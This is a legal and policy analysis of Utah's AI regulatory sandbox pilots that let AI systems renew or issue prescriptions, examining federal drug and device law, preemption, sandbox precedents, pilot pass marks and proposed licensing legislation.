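Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only with a written prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", an oral prescription that the pharmacist promptly writes down, or the prescriber's authorisation for a refill. The law treats a drug dispensed any other way as misbranded, and selling a misbranded drug is a crime. The rule doesn't affect the vitamin C and melatonin on Doctronic's formulary, which people can buy without a prescription.

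Ruth has no refills left for her lisinopril, and her doctor has not authorised more, so her renewal must count as a new prescription from a licensed practitioner. In phase one, a physician approves the renewal, which probably satisfies this rule. From phase two, no physician will look at the renewal before the pharmacist fills it.

Doctronic could argue that the prescription still comes from the physician named on it. Its terms of service support this argument, because they define each renewal as that physician's practice of medicine even without a review. The contract with Utah is less helpful, because it allows the AI to authorise the renewal and protects physicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber. A federal court might doubt that a physician who doesn't know the patient exists has issued the prescription.

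Or the AI itself could be the practitioner. The passage on prescriptions doesn't require the practitioner to be human, and it relies on other laws, mainly state ones, to determine who has a licence. But Utah has only promised not to punish unlicensed practice, which does not amount to licensing the AI. A company would have had a much better argument under the failed Idaho and Iowa bills, which would have licensed AI.

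In *Outrage of the Month*, a column for Public Citizen, Steinbrook (2026) says it is unclear "whether the word 'practitioner' can apply to a nonhuman entity". Steinbrook also suggests that Utah's waiver keeps the renewed drugs from being misbranded. That seems mistaken, because misbranding is a federal matter and Utah can waive only its own rules.

Pharmacies have particular reason to worry because the violation occurs when they dispense the drug. A cautious chain might accept Doctronic's renewals in phase one and refuse them afterwards. The federal government could solve the problem for individual drugs by making them available without a prescription, but only if the prescription requirement is not needed to protect public health. Some allergy medicines on the formulary might qualify, but it is hard to imagine that a blood thinner would.

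### Is the AI a medical device?

In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some clinical software from the FDA's device rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, software that supports clinical decisions generally has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
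- It supports a health professional's decisions rather than directing them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

Doctronic's AI works with medical information, and the photographs of pill bottles it reads are unlikely to count as medical images. In phase one, it arguably supports a physician's decision, because the physician can read the patient's answers and refuse the renewal. That argument fails in phase two, because the AI sends the prescription to the pharmacy before any professional has made a decision.

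Several outside experts think the FDA's rules apply. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the service meets the definition of a device in the agency's guidance. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen examined the pilot's legality in the New England Journal of Medicine, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Steinbrook quotes them as saying the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

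Doctronic's executives told Perrone that they consider the AI to be part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Even if they are right, the FDA's rules may also apply. A surgeon, for example, practises medicine under a state licence but uses instruments that the FDA regulates.

The FDA now discusses prescribing as something a device might do. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that "prescribing medication" is one of the paper's examples of a fully autonomous function. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches patients if the company monitors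 it closely afterwards, an arrangement similar to Utah's with Doctronic.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is weak evidence of what the law requires today. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing legal authority. The FDA (2026) took comments on the paper until 19 October.

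Another company, UpDoc, has taken a similar product through the FDA. In late June 2026, it announced clearance for software that talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their own clinician. According to Manatt Health, it was the first cleared product in which patients interact directly with a large language model. UpDoc's software changes doses, which Doctronic's may not do, but it works under a clinician who is already treating the patient. The clearance makes it harder to argue that federal review is impractical for conversational AI.

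### How much protection does the FDA's restraint give?

On 6 January 2026, the day Utah announced the pilot, the FDA said it would reduce its oversight of digital health products, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices*. Six months later, a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency "is committed to encouraging medical innovation" while "keeping safety at the center of every decision". The spokesperson added that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots, so the agency apparently does not consider UpDoc's product an AI chatbot.

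That statement contains no promise to leave Doctronic alone. The summary of the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) nevertheless reports that the FDA "has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene", which is a fair reading of the agency's conduct. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said.

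In practice, Doctronic benefits greatly from the FDA's restraint, because private citizens and state medical boards cannot bring their own cases to enforce the Act. If the FDA takes no action, Gerke and colleagues write, "nothing will happen".

Doctronic has little legal protection from federal enforcement, because the FDA has neither cleared the product nor publicly promised not to enforce the law against it. A new commissioner could change course at any time, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could still examine renewals from 2026. If Ruth were injured, her lawyer could also tell the arbitrator that no federal reviewer had checked the software. By contrast, Britain's financial regulator offered letters in its sandbox that made narrow, conditional promises.

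The FDA offers something closer to those letters. In its TEMPO pilot, makers of digital health devices can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while they treat patients in a Medicare programme and collect data. Manatt Health reports that the first participant was the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom, announced on 22 July 2026. A similar arrangement would give Doctronic much firmer protection than the FDA's silence, but it would also bring the federal scrutiny that the company has so far avoided.

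### Would preemption spare the sandboxes?

The Trump administration has not intervened against Doctronic, but it has tried to stop states from regulating AI more strictly. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order also directed agencies to identify burdensome state laws and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid restrictive AI rules.

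A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The federal government must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Sandboxes are unlikely to be challenged because they relax rules, and the funding condition may encourage them. Ordinary medical licensing laws also seem fairly safe, since they are much older than AI and apply to everyone. The Illinois therapy law is more open to challenge because it singles out AI.

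The task force took its first action against Colorado. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the state's AI Act, claiming among other things that it violated free speech and was unconstitutionally vague. The Justice Department supported the suit on 24 April, arguing that the Act's rules against algorithmic discrimination would deny people equal protection by making developers take race and sex into account. Three days later, a federal court halted enforcement while the case went on. Colorado then replaced the Act with a much weaker law.

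The case therefore put pressure on a legislature without settling the limits of federal power. The Justice Department's argument would not help a company that wants to practise medicine without a licence, because a ban on unlicensed practice doesn't require anyone to consider race or sex.

The order also required the Commerce Department to evaluate state AI laws by 11 March 2026. According to PYMNTS, the department delivered a report focusing on California, Colorado and New York, but Manatt Health wrote in July that no evaluation had been published. Both accounts could be true if the department shared the report only within the government.

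Utah has also clashed with the administration. In February 2026, the White House told Utah lawmakers that a bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans. A committee had approved it unanimously, but it died in the state senate. There is no public sign that the White House has similarly objected to Utah's sandbox, so the administration seems to oppose new duties for AI developers rather than all state action on AI.

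In March, the White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Baker Donelson's *Federal AI Framework and Trump America AI Act* describes the framework's seven legislative priorities, which include child protection, innovation and preemption of state AI laws. The framework has no legal force of its own, and its effect on sandboxes would depend on how Congress defined "state AI law."

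If Congress preempts state AI laws but defines them carelessly, it could hurt the companies it meant to help. State AI laws created the Utah and Texas sandboxes, while general licensing law bans unlicensed practice. If Congress displaced every state law about AI and nothing else, Doctronic would lose its relief and still face the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would also preempt state AI laws, would need a clear exception to avoid this. In return for preemption, the draft would require AI developers to take reasonable care and let injured people sue.

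Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. According to Manatt Health, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would not affect laws on the use of AI or laws of general applicability. Sandboxes, licensing laws and the Illinois therapy law would therefore survive. A national chatbot company would get relief from state rules on how it trains its model but would still need a different product in Illinois.

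Hooper Lundy reports that House Democrats objected to preemption, while some Republicans feared that the draft bill would slow innovation. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the bill by late July. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill.

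### Proposals to permit, waive or pay

Congress could also change the federal rules that restrict Doctronic. The most direct attempt is the Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), the bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it.

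The bill would close the gap in federal drug law and keep the states in charge of licensing. It would also require the federal review that Doctronic is not known to have sought. A state would have to decide whether a temporary sandbox contract counts as authorisation, and Utah's might not, because it only suspends enforcement. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the present law is at least unsettled, but that inference is a little weak, since legislators sometimes propose bills to clarify what they think the law already allows. The bill had not left committee by April 2026.

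Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal counterpart to Utah's programme. An AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of federal regulations that hinder its product. The company would have to explain the risks and how it would reduce them, and the agency responsible for the rule would review the request. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to a total of ten years.

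That is much longer than Utah's three-year maximum, and a company could build a national business on a ten-year exemption without anyone settling the permanent rule. The Act might help Doctronic with the FDA's device regulations, but it would probably not remove the need for a licensed practitioner, because Congress put that requirement in a statute. It would also not override state licensing law, so Doctronic would still need Utah's contract.

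Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wants Congress to create a legal safe harbour for AI companies that join a federal sandbox or a state sandbox that meets certain standards. Without it, Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze*, companies will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and one or two large states could keep Utah and Texas from learning what AI can do. The alternative would be a temporary moratorium on some state laws.

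This makes sense for the developers of large models, who sell one product across the country. It matters less for Doctronic, which can limit renewals to patients in Utah and pharmacists licensed there, and California can't do much to stop that trial. The safe harbour would be far more powerful if a company approved in Utah could also treat patients in Illinois, because Utah's officials would then be setting Illinois's licensing policy. Much would also depend on the standards for a qualifying sandbox. If Congress made publishing results a condition, Texas would have to disclose more than its law now requires.

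Other federal proposals concern payment. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft would set up a Medicare trial that pays for clinical work AI does by itself. Comments on the draft closed on 1 December.

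The agency that runs Medicare is moving in the same direction. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an eight-page plan from November under which the agency would pay for results in areas such as managing chronic disease. The plan sets a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, starts with lower-risk uses and allows AI more autonomy if the evidence supports it. The agency also wants to work with states on new ways to pay for care in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes.

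Medicare's ACCESS model, which began in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations, pays no more than $180 to $360 per patient per year for technology-supported chronic care. Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on AI because the payments are so low.

Medicare payment could give states a reason to open sandboxes, since their companies and patients would otherwise miss out, but it would not make an AI prescriber legal in a state that forbids it. Paying for results could also produce the evidence that Utah lacks. To be paid for treating Ruth, a company might have to show that her blood pressure was under control, rather than that a physician agreed with the AI.

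Federal trials can also face objections that they started without the proper consent. In January 2026, Medicare began using AI companies to review some treatment requests in six states. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the agency running Medicare should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect. Utah's medical board made a similar complaint about Doctronic.

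### How the states answer

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that it would spare companies the cost of complying with differing state laws. State officials of both parties reply that they have to act because Congress has not. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, says regulation and innovation can go together, particularly when the rules protect children and consumers. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposes preemption, arguing that states need to tailor their own responses to scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbots.

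That last point is less persuasive for prescribing. Too much potassium is as dangerous in Utah as in Illinois, so the two states have little reason to apply different safety standards to the same drug. But states differ in how hard it is to see a doctor, and a state with long waits might reasonably accept a service that another state doesn't need.

Frazier also cites Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who has pointed out that developers can't afford to train the same advanced model to two different standards. States can answer that licensing law concerns what a company does with a model after training it. Doctronic needs different permissions in different states but can use the same model in all of them. Fiefia's failed Utah bill would have required companies to publish plans, which is much cheaper than training a second model.

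Frazier also worries that the United States will fall behind rivals that don't wait for regulators. This is a serious argument about the most advanced models, but it gives the federal government little reason to decide who may renew a blood-pressure prescription in Utah.

Bressman makes a better case for national standards in medicine. American medical training varied widely in the nineteenth century, and patients suffered. A 1910 survey, the Flexner Report, exposed the differences and led to common requirements. Bressman wants similar standards for AI. Systems would be tested for failures such as made-up facts, flattery and unpredictable answers before they treat patients, whereas Utah let Doctronic launch first and collect data later.

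National bodies set most of the training and testing requirements for doctors, but each state board still grants its own medical licences. Without any federal preemption, states could treat AI the same way by requiring a shared national test and deciding for themselves what a system that passes may do.

A federal rule could also require less than the states want. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. If Congress also barred the states from requiring that information, a hospital might have to rely on whatever the seller chose to disclose.

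## Do sandbox trials turn into lasting rules?

In August 2020, before Utah had an AI office, the Utah Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services. Companies could apply to take on owners who aren't lawyers and to give legal help through software or staff without a law licence, both of which the rules for lawyers normally forbid.

By mid-2022, the court had authorised 39 firms and companies, according to Stanford Law School researchers who followed the programme for five years. Participants delivered tens of thousands of services, with fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand. That low rate is reassuring, but complaints are a weak measure of legal work. A tenant who is evicted because a program missed a defence may never learn that the defence existed. Most participants also relied on lawyers, so the complaint rate is weak evidence about software that works without one.

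The court later narrowed the sandbox by asking companies to show that they would reach people the ordinary legal market served poorly. By 2025, only 11 participants remained. Despite the low complaint rate, Utah had not made the sandbox's permissions a general rule.

In January 2021, Arizona's supreme court abolished the state's ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms without first running a sandbox trial. It also created a permanent licence for firms with non-lawyer owners, which more than 100 firms held by 2025. Licensed people must still provide the legal work in these firms, so the change did not allow software to practise law.

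### What the financial sandboxes changed

The best-known study of the British financial sandbox, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), compared firms that had entered the FCA's programme with similar firms that had not. In the two years after entry, the firms in the programme raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. Investors evidently valued a place in the sandbox. The study did not measure whether customers were better off.

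The FCA's sandbox mostly brought firms under existing law rather than changing the law. The regulator reported that about 90% of firms in its first cohort continued towards a wider launch, and that most firms with a restricted authorisation later obtained a full one.

Arizona's 2018 financial sandbox attracted roughly ten companies in its early years, far fewer than the FCA's. The legislature responded mainly by opening the sandbox to other kinds of products in 2022.

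Unlike a successful firm in a British sandbox, Doctronic cannot leave its sandbox with an ordinary licence. If its trial succeeds, either Utah will have to change the law or the service will have to put a physician back in charge of each prescription renewal.

### How Utah got its chatbot law

Utah has already passed one general law that grew out of the Office's work. HB 452, enacted in 2025, applies to every company that offers a mental health chatbot in the state.

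The law did not come from trial results. Boyd planned a bill from the start, as Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported when the Office opened in 2024. The staff surveyed licensed professionals, held a listening tour and formed focus groups. They were already revising the bill's wording by the time of the Office's first annual report, published by the Utah Legislature. The state announced its agreement with ElizaChat in December 2024, a few weeks before the 2025 session, so the pilot could not have produced much evidence by the time the session began.

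The negotiations with ElizaChat may still have helped. During them, the state had to decide what should happen if a wellness app strayed into therapy, and legislators had to address the same problem in HB 452. In that sense the contract was an early draft of a rule, although the state had not yet tested it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its findings on data provenance also helped inform HB 276, a 2026 law on deepfakes. None of its known sandbox agreements tested that subject.

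Both laws suggest that an expert office can help a legislature without waiving any rules. Surveys and interviews were probably enough to establish that a chatbot should say it isn't human. The clinical pilots matter because those methods can't show how often an AI will renew the wrong drug.

### Legion and the first published pass marks

In April 2026, Utah signed an agreement with a second prescribing company, Legion Health, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Legion's AI may renew only psychiatric medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. It may not change a dose or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

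The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers, which it says leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care. The AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

Unlike Doctronic's published contract, Legion's pilot sets numerical thresholds that the AI must meet. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the AI and physician must agree on more than 98% of them. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the fact, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month.

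These figures are demanding, since Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. The table shows an AI's chance of passing each stage at different true agreement rates, assuming the cases are independent.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | Less than 1% |
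| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second stage is therefore harder to pass. An AI with a true physician agreement rate of 97% might pass the first stage by luck, but would almost never pass both. Even one with a true rate of 99% would usually fail the second stage.

In the May data on Doctronic, the first physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, which would fall well short of Legion's standard. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic because its AI handles nearly 200 medicines for many conditions. But Utah set a pass mark for Legion in April and could have added one to Doctronic's contract too.

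If Legion pays the reviewing physicians, strict pass marks also tempt them to hold back objections, since each one delays the company's progress. The state would need to have someone else reread a sample of the approvals.

### The October pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. They could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Two go beyond prescription renewals because the AI assesses a new problem and chooses the treatment.

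| Company | Task | Main limits | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common long-term medicines | 190 medicines, no controlled substances | Running |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | No antipsychotics or benzodiazepines | Agreement signed in April |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | No new prescriptions or dose changes | Not started |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe the first treatment | Adults only, creams and gels only | Launched |
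| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans | Adult women, conservative physical therapy | Not started |

Nolla's pilot is the most significant because it allows an AI to write a patient's first prescription. The patient submits facial images and answers structured questions, and the AI picks from treatment plans the state has already approved. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month.

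The AI may choose topical drugs such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A poorly chosen cream usually causes irritation rather than a hospital stay, so acne is a sensible place to begin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it demands more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo.

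Accounts of the review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the AI prescribes to 500 patients on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that two independent physicians approve prescriptions in the first stage, with weekly reviews in the second and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third.

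The two accounts' numbers are also hard to reconcile. A company must meet the Office's pass marks "across hundreds of cases" before it can advance, but 100 patients would provide that many cases only if each had several prescriptions.

A hundred patients would also be a poor test of the hard stops. Suppose 10 of them are pregnant or have another condition that should stop the AI, and it catches all 10. An AI that missed such patients a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 10. The state could learn much more by testing the AI on a few hundred invented patients, all of whom it should refuse.

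Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, just above the required 95%. The AI also uses facial images, which may rule out the exemption from federal device rules that Doctronic might claim in its first phase. Sara Gerke, the health law professor who questioned the legality of Doctronic's pilot, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same questions about federal law, including whether the product needed federal review before launch.

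### What the state learned between contracts

Utah corrected some of its earlier mistakes in its contract with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and requires the company to submit its customer terms before launch. Doctronic currently caps its liability at the limits of its insurance, which would probably violate the ban on limiting liability.

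The contract also lets the Office require an amendment if a new law affects the agreement. The relief continues until the parties sign the amendment or the agreement ends. This clause may soon matter, because Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027 but the statute that authorises it expires on 1 July. The clause gives the parties a procedure, but a contract probably could not preserve relief after the legislature had abolished the power to grant it.

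The medical board has a larger role than it had when Doctronic launched. In 2026 it formed an AI working group, which meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals before approval. The board still has no veto, but it should no longer learn of a pilot only after patients have begun using it.

In the pilots that start new treatments, a severe adverse event also forces the company to return to having a physician review every case.

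### Hospitals and outside evaluators

The Office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two large health systems, to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hospitals could supply much of the evidence that Doctronic's pilot lacks. They have laboratory results and physicians' notes, and they can see whether patients return to the emergency department and compare patients who used an AI with similar patients who didn't.

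But evidence from a hospital may not apply to a company that works alone. A hospital's AI might catch Ruth's high potassium only because the result is in her record.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that independent auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine logs of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and try to break its safeguards. Third parties will also vet new proposals before approval. Nolla's contract allows the company to share patient data for this purpose with auditors the Office has approved.

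Letting evaluators test the AI on new cases is an improvement on having ten volunteers reread Doctronic's files, because evaluators may find mistakes that no physician noticed in the old cases. But they can't learn from logs alone what happened to patients afterwards. They would need to link the logs to medical records, which is difficult once the company has removed the names.

### The November 2026 draft

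On 24 November, the Office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the 2027 legislative session under the title "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". According to Nonalgorithmic, which quotes the text at length, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system may write notes or suggest a diagnosis, but it takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
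- A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider reviews the case.
- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review".

The definition of meaningful review does most of the work. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

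1. Checking only a sample of outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
4. Letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it.
5. Giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

By this definition, neither of Doctronic's later phases includes meaningful review. Even phase one might not qualify if the state decided that physicians see too little of each patient's record to judge a renewal.

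The draft's second and third classes overlap. A directive system acts before a provider has reviewed the case, so it also acts without what the draft defines as meaningful review. The main difference seems to be the written protocol, and an AI that follows a detailed protocol, such as Doctronic's, could belong to either class. For now the overlap would matter little, because both classes may operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement.

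That restriction would give Utah a general rule for AI that assists clinicians, but AI that acts before a clinician approves would stay in the sandbox. Even if Doctronic completed its trial with excellent results, it would have to return to physician approval when its contract ran out, unless the legislature passed another law. The legislature would also have to extend the sandbox beyond July 2027, or no company could get the agreement that the draft requires.

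I think the evidence so far justifies this caution. When the Office published the draft, Doctronic had completed too few renewals to leave phase one, and Nolla had been treating patients for less than two months. Yet the draft also shows that the state learned something from the pilots, since its list of inadequate reviews closely matches the objections that physicians and consumer advocates raised against Doctronic. Those lessons came mainly from arguments about the pilot's design, because there was hardly any outcome data.

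### Who would pay under the draft?

If an AI in the second or third class harmed a patient, the draft would treat whoever controls it as a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability.

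This would help Ruth considerably, because she could sue Doctronic for malpractice without first arguing about what duty a software company owes a patient. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital configuring such a system might also count as a controller, which could discourage hospitals from joining trials.

The draft's rule for clinicians is more lenient. A clinician who acts on an AI's mistaken output is presumed to have met the standard of care, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient can defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer.

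The risk of being blamed for missing something an AI flagged could encourage clinicians to defer to AI. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, Brown University researchers asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. That figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

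The draft's presumption would protect a clinician who wrongly agreed with an AI, but not one who wrongly overruled it. If juries are also harsher on clinicians who overrule it, agreeing becomes the safer choice in both situations. The draft also says that using or not using AI is not in itself a breach, which helps a little. A legislature that wants physicians to check an AI properly should also protect those who document a reasonable disagreement.

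Hospitals would have new duties for all their AI tools, including those that only assist. They would have to record which version is running, which patients it serves, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it, who hears about failures and who is legally responsible. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence. Recording the version would fill a gap in Doctronic's contract.

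### A licence for the AI company

The Cicero Institute, the policy group behind the failed Idaho and Iowa bills, proposes a permanent alternative to sandboxes. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a new kind of licensed provider, an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company, rather than the software, would hold the licence. Cicero argues that patients will use AI for medical advice whatever legislators do, so bringing AI into the licensed system is safer.

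The idea has circulated for most of the year. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from January, had much the same structure, including a 90-day deadline for decisions. The Iowa Legislature published a bill that used the same name for the new provider. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted it as a draft, and it becomes official ALEC policy only if the council's task force and board approve it.

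Under ALEC's text, a company would begin with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. The state could limit the company's patients, locations and conditions, and could require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider. It could then prescribe anything within its approved scope except controlled substances.

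| Subject | Utah's November draft | ALEC's model act |
|---|---|---|
| Status of an AI that acts alone | Allowed only under a temporary agreement | A service from a licensed provider |
| After a successful trial | No permanent route | Full licence |
| If officials miss a deadline | No automatic approval reported | Temporary provisional licence |
| Liability during the trial | Malpractice liability that no agreement can waive | Insurance required, with possible limits on non-economic damages |
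| Acceptance of other states' approvals | None reported | Licence by recognition, with exceptions |

The model act has several advantages. It specifies what a successful trial leads to and requires the state to publish benchmarks. It suggests malpractice cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, and requires a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for transferring patients' records if the company fails. Utah's published contract with Doctronic contains no such plan.

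Some of its other provisions would weaken the state's control. If the director of licensing does not decide on an application in time, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days, provided it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. A small agency with too many applications could therefore license AI prescribers before deciding on their applications.

The state would also find it hard to tighten the rules. A new rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do would need written findings of a risk to patients and six votes on a nine-member board. Health professionals get only four seats, and the four members chosen for expertise in fields such as technology and administration could block any restriction by themselves. The six-vote requirement does much more than stop doctors from protecting their income, because it would also block a restriction that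 had a five-vote majority.

Limits on patient numbers would also have large exceptions. A company could treat patients beyond its cap if they consented and a physician confirmed that they met one of several criteria, such as living in an area short of health professionals or having several chronic conditions. These patients may need the service most, but some of them are also the most likely to be harmed by a mistake. A trial meant to start with simple cases could soon include many difficult ones.

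The AI record-keeping rule has a similar weakness. Companies would have to preserve each version of their system's decision logic for two years so that auditors could reconstruct a decision. But the rule excludes components the company cannot access, such as another firm's large language model. If a prescribing service were built on such a model, auditors might not be able to reconstruct the model's judgement, even if they could replay every other step.

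The act also describes AI as a clinical service rather than a federally regulated device, but a state cannot exempt a product from federal device law by relabeling it.

Commercial interests may be behind these proposals. Cicero Institute founder Joe Lonsdale is also a venture capitalist whose firm, 8VC, invests in health care companies. Legislators should ask which companies would benefit from automatic approvals and limits on damages, though this does not make the argument for licensing wrong.

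### Do company-specific waivers scale?

The Foundation for American Innovation supports sandboxes. Its *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) praises Utah for letting an agency grant waivers, because established professions would find it easier to block each change in the legislature. But it warns that waivers for named companies risk preferential treatment and require too much paperwork to be a long-term solution.

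The charge of preferential treatment is partly right. A contract with one company gives its competitors no rights, and companies doing similar work have received different terms. Doctronic signed without the published pass marks that Legion later had to meet, and it began with customer terms that Nolla's contract would forbid. As the earliest company, Doctronic had the loosest rules, but it also faced the most criticism and had the fewest examples to follow.

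On the other hand, three companies now have agreements with Utah to renew prescriptions, so Doctronic does not have a monopoly. The Office publishes the contracts, so a competitor can see what the state accepted and ask for the same. There is no public evidence that the Office has favoured a company for improper reasons, but a list of approved pilots would not reveal such favouritism because it leaves out rejected applicants. The Office could publish how many applications it rejected and why, without naming anyone.

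The concern about scale is stronger. Utah made its first agreement with a company in 2024, two more in 2025 and four in 2026, not counting the health systems. Each clinical applicant still has to go through the Office's eight-step process, usually with several rounds of revision. If the product uses generative AI, the company must also list the attacks it has already tried on it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Once all five clinical companies are operating, they will send the Office 60 monthly reports a year. That is manageable, but fifty companies would send 600, and someone would have to check them.

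The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that states move from waivers for individual companies to waivers tied to performance. The state would publish a standard for a task, and any company that met it would get the same relief. HB 452 already works roughly like this for chatbots, since a company can earn the law's protection without negotiating a contract.

Writing such a standard for prescribing is harder, because the agreement rates in the current pilots are not comparable. A company can raise its rate by escalating every difficult patient or by choosing a short list of simple drugs. Reviewing physicians also differ in how strict they are. A rule that required 98% agreement and nothing else would reward companies for finding easy cases and lenient reviewers.

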